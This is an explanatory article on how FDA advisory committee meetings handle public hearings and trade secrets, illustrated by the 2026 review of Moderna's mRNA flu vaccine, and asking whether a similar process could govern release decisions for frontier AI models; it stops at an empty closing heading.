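# Public hearings and trade secrets in FDA advisory review, and whether the process could work for frontier AI

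## How an FDA advisory committee meeting works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs, vaccines and many medical devices can be sold. To approve a product, the agency must conclude that it is safe and effective for its intended use. Before some of these decisions, the FDA consults an advisory committee, a standing group of outside experts that hears the evidence in public and gives a nonbinding opinion, usually by vote. Some people who work on AI policy have proposed using these meetings as a template for reviewing powerful AI models before release. The companies that build these models now largely decide for themselves whether to release them.

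The company whose product is under review, called the sponsor, runs the trials or pays others to run them, and sends the results to the FDA with its application. FDA scientists then do their own analysis of the data, and the agency usually decides on that basis, without consulting an advisory committee. A vaccine committee meeting announced in May 2026 was only the second advisory committee meeting in ten months, according to the trade publication BioSpace (*Moderna’s once-rebuffed mRNA flu shot to face scrutiny from FDA adcomm*). The commissioner, who heads the agency, can call a committee on any matter before the FDA when a public hearing seems to be in the public interest. For a few subjects, such as the safety of colour additives, federal regulations specifically provide for a committee hearing (eCFR, *Scope*).

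The FDA says it wants independent, professional outside advice on complex scientific, technical and policy issues, and it has 50 committees and panels to provide it. A typical committee includes doctors who treat the disease in question, biostatisticians, epidemiologists and a patient or consumer representative, according to *FDA Advisory Committees*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*. It also includes a nonvoting industry representative. In September 2026 the agency began a nationwide search for new members, with vacancies in fields from oncology to medical devices (FDA, 2026).

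### What the law requires of any such group

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) covers outside groups that advise federal agencies, including the FDA's committees. Its main requirements are in the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022). Every meeting must be open to the public. The agency must announce it in good time in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, unless the president decides otherwise for national security reasons. Interested people may attend, speak to the committee or file a written statement, subject to reasonable rules.

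The committee must also keep minutes that list who was there, what they discussed and what they concluded, and the chair certifies that the minutes are accurate. The public may inspect the papers that the committee received or wrote, except for anything the government can withhold under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records. The committee can meet only if a federal officer is present throughout. The officer approves the agenda and may adjourn the meeting in the public interest. The head of the agency can close part of a meeting, but must give the reasons in a written decision.

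FACA calls for balanced membership, and people have gone to court over what balance means. Members' conflict-of-interest rules come from the part of the criminal code that covers federal employees, rather than from FACA, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. Those employees include "special government employees," who serve temporarily as experts. The FDA's guidance on its public hearings (2013) lists what such members must report: stocks, grants, consulting, teaching, expert testimony, patents and royalties connected with the topic. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an employer count as the member's own. A member with a disqualifying interest can take part only with a waiver, which the agency posts on its website.

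FACA does not cover every expert the FDA consults. The regulation on scope excludes a consulting firm the agency hires, two or more consultants who meet with staff ad hoc, and a committee that supplies information without opinions or recommendations. So an agency can often lawfully get expert advice in private. The open-meeting duties apply when it seeks independent recommendations from a continuing group.

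### From the notice to the vote

A meeting on 18 June 2026 shows the usual order. It considered mFlusiva, Moderna's messenger RNA (mRNA) influenza vaccine for adults aged 50 and over. Earlier in the year the FDA had refused to review the application, and Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's center for vaccines and other biological products, said that Moderna had not supported it with an adequate trial. One complaint was that, for older people, Moderna had not at first compared its vaccine with the high-dose shot that is their standard care. Days later the agency agreed to review a narrower application, as BioSpace recounted in *FDA, Moderna appear aligned on mRNA flu shot heading into adcomm*.

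The FDA must publish the time and place of a meeting in the Federal Register at least 15 days ahead. It gave 27 days' notice of the mFlusiva meeting. *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2026), published on 22 May, named the product and opened a public file for written comments. Anyone who wanted to speak had to apply by noon on 8 June and briefly describe the evidence or argument they planned to present. Written comments had to arrive by 12 June to reach the committee members. The file stayed open until 17 June, but comments that arrived after 12 June would go only to the FDA.

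Before a meeting, the sponsor and the FDA each prepare briefing documents that set out their analyses for the members. The FDA removes protected passages from the public versions. Members get their copies well in advance, according to *Chance*. The public gets much less time, since the FDA commits only to posting the documents two business days before the meeting, or on the day itself if it cannot meet that schedule. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported that the documents for the Thursday meeting on mFlusiva came out that Tuesday. The deadline for speakers had passed eight days before their release, and the deadline for comments to the committee had passed four days before. Outsiders could still revise a talk in the remaining two days, but it was too late to send the members a written reply to the briefing documents through the public file.

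The meeting took place online and was streamed live on YouTube. The agenda in the FDA's *193rd Meeting of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2026) divided the day as follows.

| Time | Part of the meeting |
|---|---|
| 8:30–8:50 | Opening, roll call and conflict-of-interest statement |
| 8:50–9:10 | Introduction by FDA staff |
| 9:10–9:50 | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on flu surveillance and how well vaccines work |
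| 9:50–10:10 | An outside scientist on current flu vaccines and how to improve them |
| 10:20–11:20 | Moderna's presentation |
| 11:20–12:20 | FDA reviewers' presentation |
| 1:00–2:00 | Open public hearing |
| 2:00–3:00 | More questions to the presenters |
| 3:00–4:00 | Committee discussion and vote |

Moderna and the FDA reviewers each had an hour, including ten minutes for questions. Moderna's executives presented the burden of influenza in older adults and the vaccine's efficacy, safety, and balance of benefit and risk. Two FDA physicians then gave their own review of the vaccine's efficacy, immune response, and safety. The *Chance* article recommends that new members read the FDA's document before the sponsor's, because knowing the agency's concerns makes the sponsor's document easier to judge.

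After the public hearing and a final hour of questions, the committee members discussed the evidence. The public may listen to this discussion but may speak only with the chair's consent. The FDA had asked the committee to vote separately on whether the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks in people aged 50 to 64 and in people aged 65 and over.

Under the eCFR's *Meetings of an advisory committee*, a majority of the voting members is normally a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. A member who disagrees may file a separate report. In 2008, the FDA began recommending that members vote simultaneously, because people who vote in turn may be influenced, perhaps without noticing, by those who voted before them. *FDA Addresses Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* (Fiano, 2008) reports that under the new practice, the panel hears the result immediately and the FDA posts how each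 member voted.

The panel voted unanimously for mFlusiva in both age groups, with a 9–0 vote for the younger group (Alvarado, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*, 2026). The FDA approved the vaccine on 5 August (ABC News, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine*, 2026).

Other votes are more divided. In September 2026 a panel considered Galleri, a blood test from the company Grail that looks for many kinds of cancer at once. The members voted unanimously that the test was safe, 6–4 that it was effective, and 7–2, with one abstention, that its probable benefits outweighed its risks. Kelly (2026), in *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*, described a day of debate about false results and about whether people who test negative might skip the screening that doctors already recommend. A record like that is more useful to the agency than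 a simple yes because it shows where the members had doubts.

The FDA usually follows its committees' advice, and investors know this. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described controversial meetings in an earlier period that drew 300 to 400 people, including competitors' staff and investment advisers. But the decision rests with the agency, and ultimately with its commissioner, who may hold the post only briefly. Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, that some analysts expected the FDA to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term.

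### The open public hearing

The hour after lunch on 18 June was the open public hearing, which every FDA committee meeting includes. The rules for these meetings are in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the collection of US agencies' binding rules. Section 14.25, reproduced in FindLaw's *Portions of advisory committee meetings*, divides a meeting into an open public hearing, an open committee discussion and, where the law allows, a closed presentation of data and closed deliberations. The committee must hold its discussion in the open as far as feasible.

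Section 14.29 governs the hearing. The hearing must last at least an hour unless the speakers finish sooner, and the chair may extend it. To be sure of a place, a speaker must tell the FDA before the meeting what the talk is about and how long it should take. The agency's designated officer then decides in advance when each person will speak and for how long. People who haven't registered may speak if the chair allows it. The chair may give speakers extra time but may not shorten their allotted time without their consent.

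The FDA usually gives each speaker five to ten minutes. When too many people apply, it may shorten the slots, ask people with similar views to combine their talks, or draw lots. It may also turn away someone whose subject is unrelated to the committee's work. Staff time the talks and may switch off the microphone of a speaker who will not stop. The sponsor may not use this hour, though other companies may. Speakers' handouts go into the permanent record, and their remarks appear in a transcript that the FDA posts about three to four weeks later.

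Under section 14.29, the public hearing is "ordinarily" the first part of a meeting, but at the mFlusiva meeting the public spoke after the main presentations by the company and the FDA reviewers. One advantage of this order is that speakers can respond to the presentations as well as the briefing documents.

The weak point of the public hearing is that speakers, unlike committee members, do not have to report their financial interests. The chair opens the hearing by stating that the FDA encourages speakers to disclose any relevant interest, such as a grant from the sponsor or a company's payment for their travel, but that they may speak even if they choose not to. Members may question a speaker about the talk, but under FDA guidance neither they nor the chair should press a speaker about financial ties, so the committee may never learn of them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group,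 asked the agency to permit such questions, and the agency refused, as the Pink Sheet reported in *FDA Policy On Financial Conflicts Of Public Speakers At Advisory Panels Unchanged*.

### How far the process is adversarial

The sponsor and the FDA staff each present their interpretation of the same trials to committee members who belong to neither group, so the members hear both arguments when the two disagree. A committee is well suited to examine a dispute like Prasad's objection to the comparison vaccine Moderna used, because it concerns what a trial can show and the members know how such trials work.

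FDA reviewers have no duty to oppose the sponsor. By June 2026 the agency and Moderna appeared to largely agree, and the committee members then heard two presentations that supported the same conclusion. When that happens, nobody has the job of making the best case against approval. A critic can sign up to speak at the public hearing, but gets perhaps ten minutes and has no data beyond what the FDA and the sponsor have released. *Chance* points out that the members receive both sides' analyses, with arguments for and against, but no data set to analyze themselves.

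The procedure is also very different from a trial. Under section 14.29, only the chair and the members may question a speaker. Other participants may comment on or rebut what a speaker said, but they may not interrupt, and they may question a committee member only if that member agrees. The rules of evidence do not apply, and nobody may object that information is inadmissible. There is no cross-examination, so if a company's scientist gives a vague answer, an outside critic cannot ask a follow-up question, and a committee member has to notice and ask again.

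The FDA has a stricter form of hearing for people with a legal right to one, and for other matters when the commissioner thinks it is in the public interest (eCFR, *Formal Evidentiary Public Hearing*). Under section 12.87, on FindLaw, witnesses testify under oath, mostly in writing. A party may cross-examine them in person if other ways of establishing the facts are inadequate and a refusal would harm its case, or if cross-examination is the most efficient way to clarify the point. Whoever contends that a product is safe or effective must prove it.

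The Public Board of Inquiry, which the FDA has rarely used, falls between the two. The eCFR's *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* describes it as "a scientific inquiry rather than a legal trial". The board normally has three qualified members. The commissioner chooses one from the FDA side's nominees, one from the other parties' nominees, and the chair from any source. Before the first hearing, each participant must hand over the factual documents in its files that bear on the issues, including unfavourable ones. Participants may question one another if the chair thinks it will help. Unlike an advisory committee, the board acts as a tribunal and issues a decision with findings and detailed reasons.

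The first board reviewed the sweetener aspartame. The FDA approved it in July 1974, over the objections of John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied the effects of certain amino acids on animal brains, and James Turner, a lawyer who filed jointly with a consumer group. They gave up their right to a formal hearing on condition that the FDA set up a board of outside scientists. An audit of research conducted by the sponsor, G. D. Searle, then delayed the board's hearing for years. According to *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), the board heard three days of testimony in January and February 1980. That October it agreed with Searle about brain damage but found that studies in rats had not ruled out brain tumours, and it withdrew the approval.

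The commissioner overturned that result in July 1981 and let aspartame onto the market, nearly seven years after the objections by the FDA's timeline. Much of the delay came from the audit, so the case is poor evidence that boards are slow. It does show that the head of the agency could overrule even a tribunal with power to decide. The two sides also disagreed less about the rat studies than the outcome suggests. The objectors said that the data showed aspartame to be neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, and that the law put the burden on Searle to resolve the doubt. The commissioner agreed that Searle bore that burden and held that it had met it.

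### Who decides on an AI model

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general AI models. Before they release a model, they usually run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could help someone do serious harm. Testers may ask it for help with the laboratory steps behind a biological weapon and have specialists grade the answers, or have it try to break into a practice computer network. The developer compares the results with its safety framework, a published set of rules for which safeguards each result requires before release. If a model could help someone with modest training make a known pathogen, the framework might require the developer to add filters that block those requests and to protect the model better against theft before releasing it.

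In the United States, the developer generally makes that comparison and decides whether to release the model. Government institutes and outside specialists have tested some models before release, but a developer does not need a federal agency's approval the way Moderna needed the FDA's for mFlusiva. The same company writes the framework, interprets the results and earns money from the release.

People propose the FDA as a model because a drug company, despite having secrets and a great deal of money at stake, has to defend its evidence in public before outsiders, alongside a separate analysis by government scientists. FDA advisers answer questions about a decision that the agency has to make, using data that the company had to submit. An AI committee would also need an agency with a decision to make and a requirement that developers submit data. Without these, it could discuss only what a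 developer chose to present.

Unlike most drug applications, AI evaluations also contain hazardous details, which would help someone cause harm if published. Examples are the exact steps of a dangerous procedure that a model got right, or the wording that got past its safeguards. A leak of a vaccine maker's production method loses the company money to its competitors, but a leak of a working answer about a pathogen endangers people who have no part in the proceeding, and no court can order the information back.

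## How trade secrets are kept out of an open meeting

A drug company's application to the FDA contains information that competitors could use, such as the steps for making the product and the names of suppliers. To keep that information private, the FDA removes protected passages from the briefing documents before posting them. It can also close part of the meeting to the public if committee members need to discuss those passages.

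### What the FDA treats as secret

Section 20.61 of *Public Information*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines two kinds of protected business information. A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make or process a product, and that took innovation or substantial effort to develop. It must relate directly to production. The exact conditions under which a vaccine maker encloses messenger RNA in tiny particles of fat could qualify.

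Confidential commercial information is valuable information that a business uses and customarily keeps from the public. An example is a list of the hospitals that buy a company's heart valve and the price each one pays. A competitor would want the list, but it is not a trade secret because it isn't used to make the valves.

The FDA may not publish either kind, and the two look the same when redacted from a briefing document. But the commercial category is much broader because it can cover almost any part of a business. Whether information qualifies also depends partly on how its owner has treated it. A company that has presented a result at conferences can hardly argue that it keeps the result in strict confidence.

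A company can state in writing which passages of a document it considers exempt from FOIA, and that statement lasts ten years. If someone requests the document in that time and the FDA thinks it may have to comply, the agency normally notifies the company, which has ten working days to object. The FDA has no duty to withhold a document just because it is stamped "confidential".

The FDA's stated policy is to disclose as much as it can while respecting privacy, property rights in trade secrets and its own need for frank internal discussion. When it deletes part of a record, it must normally show where the deletion is, how long it is and which exemption applies. A reader can then see, for example, that half a page on manufacturing is missing and decide whether to contest the deletion. If secret and public material cannot be separated, the FDA may withhold both.

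### The duty to publish committee papers

FACA makes committee papers easier to get than most other government records. Under FOIA alone, a person has to request a record, and the agency decides whether to release it. The FDA has 20 working days to answer and may extend that period, so a committee could meet and vote before the requester received anything.

The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees advisory committees across the government. According to its *Public Access to Records (FACA)*, agencies may not require FOIA requests for committee papers that no exemption covers. The GSA cites *Food Chemical News v. Department of Health and Human Services*, in which a federal appeals court held that an agency must generally make available everything a committee received or wrote.

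FOIA determines what the agency may remove. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and its sixth covers personal details such as the identities of trial participants. According to the GSA, the fifth exemption, for internal government memos, does not let an agency withhold an advisory committee's internal deliberations. The FDA has to find the protected passages before each meeting instead of waiting for a FOIA request.

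The FDA adopted this practice after the consumer group Public Citizen sued to have the members' papers made public before meetings. The docket for *Public Citizen Heal. v. FDA* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1999) shows that the group sued on 21 January 1999 and that the case closed on 7 March 2000. Public Citizen's *After Being Pressured, FDA Posts Committee Materials on Web Well in Advance* gives January 2000 as the date of the settlement, in which the FDA agreed to publish the papers 24 hours before meetings. The Pink Sheet's *Celebrex information disclosure* mentions a July settlement. July 1999 fits the other dates better, because the FDA announced its new policy on 30 November 1999.

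In *Disclosure of Materials Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999), the FDA interpreted FACA as requiring it to release the papers given to committee members "before or at the time of" an open meeting, whenever practicable and subject to the FOIA exemptions. It also committed to using its discretion over data in drug applications in line with that interpretation. The policy applied to meetings of the FDA's drug center from 1 January 2000.

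Public Citizen also went to court over what the FDA could remove. The Pink Sheet reported that on 19 January, Judge James Robertson ordered the agency to release raw patient data from the committee's papers on Celebrex, an arthritis drug made by Searle, the company in the aspartame case. He found that no FOIA exemption covered the data, but he refused the group's request for the names of Searle's investigators and the titles of their unpublished articles.

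The drug center drafted instructions for sponsors on preparing papers under the new policy, and the biologics and device centers drafted their own in 2001. The FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) replaced the three drafts with one set of recommendations for the whole agency. Like other FDA guidance, it is not binding, but a sponsor that ignores its deadlines risks having the committee meet without reading the sponsor's document.

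### What the public normally sees

The 2008 guidance lists what the FDA will generally publish and, separately, what it will generally withhold. The main entries are below.

| Normally public | Normally withheld |
|---|---|
| Summaries of safety and effectiveness data, from people and from laboratory or animal studies | Raw data from those studies |
| Summaries of adverse reactions | Information that would invade someone's privacy |
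| Trial protocols, or summaries of them | Manufacturing processes and quality control |
| Statistical plans and analyses | Supplier names, customer lists, production costs and product failure rates |
| Proposed label information, such as uses, doses and warnings | Details of the formulation that are not on the label |
| A general description of how the product works | Engineering details outside both the proposed label and the meeting's agenda |

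The FDA uses "raw data" to mean a complete set of the forms, tables or line-by-line listings that record what happened to each participant. It treats raw data as generally exempt from disclosure despite the Celebrex ruling, which concerned the papers on one drug. A summary may still include examples of particular findings. Outsiders can therefore check whether a sponsor's conclusions follow from its published totals, but they cannot run a new analysis.

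Some of the information in the left-hand column would have been confidential earlier in a product's development. The FDA publishes it at the time of a meeting because a committee often cannot judge safety and effectiveness without it. Sponsors go before a committee knowing that competitors will be able to read the main trial results, including any disappointing ones, possibly months before the product is on sale.

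Whether an engineering detail stays secret can depend on the question before the committee. If members must decide whether a pump's valve design is safe, the design itself is under discussion, and the FDA has much less reason to withhold it. The protection for manufacturing processes doesn't depend on the question. The FDA can usually keep them secret with little effect on the debate, because members can judge whether a vaccine prevented illness in a trial without knowing how the company mixed it.

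The lists do not perfectly separate commercial information from safety information. Failure rates are on the withheld list, for example, but a high failure rate in a heart valve would matter a great deal to patients as well as embarrass its maker. The FDA says neither list is exhaustive or absolute, so it could publish such a figure. A sponsor can also argue for withholding something on the public list by showing that its release would probably cause "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court rejected that test in a 2019 FOIA case.

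### From the first notice to the posted documents

A sponsor can avoid most redaction work by writing a document that contains nothing secret, which the FDA strongly encourages. The deadline for submitting such a document is 22 business days before the meeting, rather than 42 for one with passages the sponsor wants to protect, so the sponsor has four more weeks to prepare. The FDA checks documents submitted as containing nothing secret for private personal information but not for trade secrets, so a company that leaves one in by mistake cannot expect the agency to catch it.

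The timetable for a document with redactions begins eleven weeks before the meeting.

| Business days before the meeting | What happens |
|---|---|
| 55 | The FDA tells the sponsor that a committee will consider its product |
| 42 | The sponsor submits a full version and a redacted version |
| 34 | The FDA tells the sponsor whether it agrees with the redactions |
| 33–29 | The two sides discuss any disagreement |
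| 28 | The FDA gives its final decision on the sponsor's document |
| 22 | The sponsor submits the final version or versions |
| 21–14 | The FDA sends full documents to the members, and sends the sponsor the public version of its own document |
| 13–9 | The sponsor may object to what the FDA's document would reveal |
| 7 | The FDA sends the public versions for posting |
| At least 2 full days | The FDA posts both documents |

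The sponsor has to explain in detail why each redacted passage is exempt. It should also show how much it has removed, for instance by noting that two paragraphs are missing. The FDA warns sponsors that they will have difficulty claiming secrecy for anything they plan to discuss in the open meeting.

If the FDA rejects a redaction, the sponsor can either let the public read the passage or remove it from the document. Removing it keeps the information from the public, but the committee members do not get it from the sponsor either. FDA reviewers still have the full application and can raise the point in their own document, although the sponsor may object to that disclosure too.

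The sponsor's last resort is to sue in federal court. The FDA will not release the disputed passage while the case is open, and it may postpone the meeting. A company waiting for approval therefore has a reason not to sue over a minor detail. The rules are similar when somebody requests a record under FOIA. If the FDA rejects a company's objection, the company has five days to sue, and the FDA then withholds the record until all appeals are over.

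Committee members receive the complete documents, including the passages withheld from the public. The FDA identifies those passages and warns members in writing not to discuss them in open session. The sponsor should not discuss them there either. Members who serve as special government employees have the same duty of secrecy as FDA staff. For example, if a member suspects that an impurity from a confidential production step caused a side effect, the member can ask openly about the side effect but cannot describe the step.

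The sponsor gets to read the FDA's document at least a week before the public does, so that it can check for trade secrets. The sponsor also learns which criticisms to prepare for, while outside critics have two days to read the document and prepare.

That delay is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own regulations. Section 14.75, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Minutes and reports of advisory committee meetings*, makes written information for a meeting public "at the same time it is made available to the committee". Under the guidance, members receive their papers 21 to 14 business days before a meeting, but the public may not receive them until two business days before. When the FDA once proposed to amend its rules on when these papers become public, Public Citizen objected in *Comments On Public Hearing Before a Public Advisory Committee* that the change would needlessly delay access to safety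 and efficacy summaries. The section's wording dates from 1989 or earlier, so the FDA appears to have left it unchanged and to rely on its interpretation of FACA, under which the papers need only be public by the time of the meeting.

The FDA can choose to publish sooner. Public Citizen reported that the agency posted the papers for one May meeting eight days ahead.

### Closing part of a meeting

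Sometimes a committee cannot answer its question without discussing protected information. In September 1995, for example, the FDA (1995) scheduled a closed discussion of trade secrets and confidential commercial information in pending applications for generic drugs. A generic applicant has to show that its copy matches an existing drug, so the experts may need to examine the formulation itself.

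Section 14.27 (on FindLaw) forbids the FDA from closing an entire committee meeting. To close part of one, the agency's designated officer must first write a request giving the subject and reasons. The commissioner decides in writing, with the agreement of the FDA's chief counsel. The commissioner must find that the closure is necessary and allowed under federal open-meetings law, and must keep it as short as possible. The FDA announces the reasons in the Federal Register notice of the meeting. These steps make it hard for a committee to go into closed session on the day because an awkward question has come up.

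The FDA may ordinarily close a portion for four subjects:

- internal drafts, if early release would significantly impede what the agency plans to do
- trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information
- files from law enforcement investigations
- matters that would clearly invade someone's privacy

Hazardous details are not on this list. The regulation also names subjects that should ordinarily stay open, including general test methods for a class of drugs, information that is already public, and the drafting of advice, unless there is an independent reason to keep it secret. A committee that has heard a trade secret in private therefore normally has to return to the open session to work out its recommendation, unless the matter is so intertwined with the secret that members cannot discuss it separately.

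A subject that qualifies for closure may still have a public part. Under section 14.25 on FindLaw, a sponsor that can summarize protected data without revealing anything exempt must present the summary in the open portion. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also allows people at drug committee meetings to summarize and discuss information in open session even if the FDA does not release the record it comes from. Where practicable, the closed portion comes after the open one, so the public hears the main discussion before having to leave.

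The list of people who may stay depends on the subject. For trade secrets and confidential commercial information, section 14.27 admits:

- the voting members
- nonvoting consumer representatives who are special government employees
- the designated officer and a transcriber
- consultants, and FDA employees whom the chair invites
- the people presenting the data, with a reasonable number of colleagues

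The nonvoting industry representative is not on the list. That person may work for a competitor and could not forget a rival's production method after returning to work. When the FDA closes part of a meeting to protect internal drafts, personal information or investigation files, all committee members may stay, including the industry representative, but consultants have to leave.

If the designated officer and the chair let someone who is not entitled to attend into a closed portion of a meeting, that portion becomes open to anyone who is interested. A person who enters without permission must leave at once, and the intrusion does not make the transcript public.

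Only the FDA may record a closed portion of a meeting. It keeps the transcript confidential, may not discard or erase it, and leaves it out of the official record, according to CustomsMobile. The public gets either minutes of the closed portion or, if the FDA cannot release those promptly, a short summary of what the committee considered. Minutes of closed deliberations do not name members unless they ask to be named. Members may talk about the meeting afterwards but may not attribute views to individuals or reveal vote counts from the closed session, under section 14.22 of the eCFR.

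A committee that holds a significant part of a meeting in private must also report on its activities at least once a year. The FDA's *Advisory Committees; Filing of Closed Meeting Reports* (2018) announced that such reports had been filed. Outsiders can learn from them how often a committee meets in private and on what subjects, but not whether a particular secret affected the advice, because the transcript that would show this stays with the FDA.

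### The documents on Moderna's flu vaccine

The June 2026 meeting on mFlusiva had no closed portion. Moderna's *mRNA-1010 Influenza Vaccine for Adults ≥50 Years Old* (2026), which uses the vaccine's development name, is marked "Available for Public Release" on its cover, the guidance's label for a document without redactions. The guidance sets deadlines in business days, which made Moderna's document due on 18 May. A redacted version would have been due on 20 April.

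Moderna's document and the FDA's both describe the main trial in detail. Researchers in 11 countries gave mFlusiva to about half of more than 40,000 adults aged 50 and over, and a standard-dose flu vaccine to the rest. During one flu season, 411 of the 20,179 people in the mFlusiva group had a confirmed flu illness that met the trial's definition (2.0%), compared with 557 of 20,124 in the other group (2.8%). Moderna reported a relative vaccine efficacy of 26.6% (95% confidence interval 16.7% to 35.4%), which means that people who received mFlusiva became ill at a rate about a quarter lower than people who received the standard vaccine.

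An outsider can roughly check this figure from the published totals. Dividing the first group's risk by the second's gives 0.736, or a reduction of 26.4%. Moderna's figure differs slightly because its statistical model accounts for when people fell ill, their age group and whether they had a flu vaccine the season before. An outsider would need the participants' individual records, which are raw data, to reproduce that model.

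The documents also include results less favorable to Moderna. Reactions in the week after the injection, most of them mild or moderate, were more common with mFlusiva than with the other vaccines. The FDA (2026) noted that the efficacy data covered a single flu season and did not establish how well the vaccine works in very frail older adults or people with weakened immune systems, who face the highest risk from influenza. There were also too few cases of influenza B to be confident that mFlusiva protects against it better than the standard vaccine. The estimated benefit was 29.1%, but the confidence interval ran from −18.5% to 57.5%, so the data could not rule out that mFlusiva was worse.

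Readers could see both the numbers and the agency's reservations in the dispute over the comparison vaccine. Among people aged 65 and over, mFlusiva's relative efficacy was 27.4%, but the comparison was with a standard-dose vaccine, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does not prefer for that age group. Moderna therefore relied on a separate trial in about 3,000 older adults, in which mFlusiva produced higher antibody levels than a high-dose vaccine for all four strains tested. The FDA asked the committee whether the antibody results were a reasonable basis for predicting a benefit in older people.

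Journalists used the documents on the day the FDA posted them. Alvarado (2026) reported on 16 June, in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*, that agency scientists had expressed skepticism about the evidence of benefit. The FDA's own wording was milder. Its reviewers found no major deficiencies in the efficacy data and listed four issues for the committee to consider. Readers could compare the news report with the original to judge how serious the doubts were.

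The method for making the vaccine stayed private. Both documents give the dose, 12.5 micrograms of RNA for each of three flu strains, and explain in general terms that fat particles carry the RNA into cells. In its description of the vaccine, Moderna calls the particle "proprietary" and does not give its recipe. The FDA mentions two mutations that stabilize the influenza B protein, but its product description does not identify them. The members could still judge the trial results without these details.

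When a company writes around its secrets instead of redacting them, as Moderna did, no blacked-out passages show outsiders where it left something out. The committee members had the same Moderna document as the public, so they could not see the omissions either. The safeguard was that the FDA's reviewers had the whole application and wrote their own account of it. Moderna also published an errata sheet for its document, and the first correction was to the summary of clinical data (Moderna, 2026).

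Public Citizen (2026) cited the FDA's briefing document in its statement on the meeting, 27 years after suing for similar papers. The group praised the agency for consulting the committee and urged it to convene its committees more often. The committee's unanimous vote for the vaccine does little to show whether publishing the evidence changed the FDA's mind. Bloomberg Law's *Moderna mRNA Flu Vaccine Wins FDA Advisory Committee Backing* (2026) described the agency as already backing away from decisions made under its previous leadership.

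The FDA's approval letter of 5 August, *BLA Approval* (2026), shows more plainly what the agency considers secret. It gives the finished vaccine's shelf life, 12 months at 2–8 °C, because pharmacies need to know it. The FDA removed the shelf life and storage temperature of the RNA ingredient, which only the manufacturer handles. It also removed the locations of the factories that make, fill and package the vaccine. A code beside these gaps cites FOIA's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

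Other redactions in the letter are marked with the code for personal privacy, including the one covering the name of the recipient at Moderna. The FDA's *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum* (2026), released after the approval, also leaves the reviewers' names blank. Those blanks are unrelated to trade secrets. FDA regulations normally require the agency to leave its employees' names in public records, but it may delete them to protect an informant or an employee's safety, or in other extraordinary circumstances.

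The FDA granted accelerated approval for people aged 65 and over based on the antibody results. As a condition, Moderna must compare mFlusiva with a high-dose vaccine in older Americans and deliver the final report by 31 May 2030. If the study does not confirm a benefit, the FDA may withdraw the approval for that group. The agency had included a synopsis of the study's protocol in its June briefing document, so members and outsiders could examine the plan before the vote.

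## Public hearings before a decision, or publication after it

At an advisory committee meeting, the public hears the evidence and the FDA's doubts before the agency decides. After deciding, the agency can publish a letter or review that explains its reasons. Moderna's flu vaccine got both, but most products never go before a committee. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, argued that published letters made meetings on individual drugs redundant. Former officials and academics who study the agency disagreed. AI developers already publish accounts of their safety tests when they release a model, so there is a similar dispute over whether that is enough.

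### What a hearing adds

Tidmarsh ran the drug center from July until autumn 2025. His critics replied in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

Robert Califf, FDA commissioner in 2016–17 and again from 2022 to January 2025, called Tidmarsh's reasoning "hard to follow". In his view, meetings help the agency's staff learn what other experts think before making a final decision, and help the public understand the competing opinions. Califf sometimes disagreed with committees as commissioner, and he once suggested that they might do better to discuss products without voting on them. The discussion would still be public, but the agency could disagree with a committee without the awkwardness of overruling a recorded vote.

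Holly Fernandez Lynch, a professor of bioethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that outside experts may ask questions that neither the company nor the FDA had thought of. For example, a doctor who orders screening every week might ask whether a negative Galleri result could lead people to skip their usual cancer screening, which can't be determined from the test's accuracy figures. Fernandez Lynch added that the public has few other chances to comment on FDA decisions.

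Reshma Ramachandran, a clinician and health services researcher at Yale, said that the FDA often asks committees to help settle disagreements among its own staff. These disagreements can come out at a meeting, but a letter to a company normally gives one position for the whole agency, so a reader may not learn that the reviewers were split.

Peter Lurie, an associate FDA commissioner until 2017 who now heads the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, objected to the timing. He said people learn from a rejection letter what the FDA decided and why, but at a meeting they learn what the agency is considering and can give input while it can still matter. This argument is stronger the earlier people get the evidence. Outsiders had the briefing documents for two days before the meeting on Moderna's vaccine.

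The FDA's rejection letters also explain the kind of decision that is easier to reverse. A company that disagrees with a rejection can revise its application and try again, although patients may wait longer for a useful drug. After a mistaken approval, people are already taking the product. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes a significant drop in the FDA's ability to act once a product is on the market.

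A meeting also leaves a transcript that people can often go back to if they think the FDA got an approval wrong, as the regulatory consultant Steven Grossman explained in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, even though a committee had voted against it because members felt it did little to treat the disease. The vote gave critics a recorded opinion from independent experts to cite against the agency's decision.

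Some supporters of the meetings represent companies or patients waiting for products to be approved. A spokesperson for the drug industry's main trade group called the advisory committees an important resource. Jamie Sullivan of the EveryLife Foundation, which works on rare diseases, said that other developers learn from the discussions how the FDA approaches such products (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*).

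### Proposals for FDA-style approval of AI

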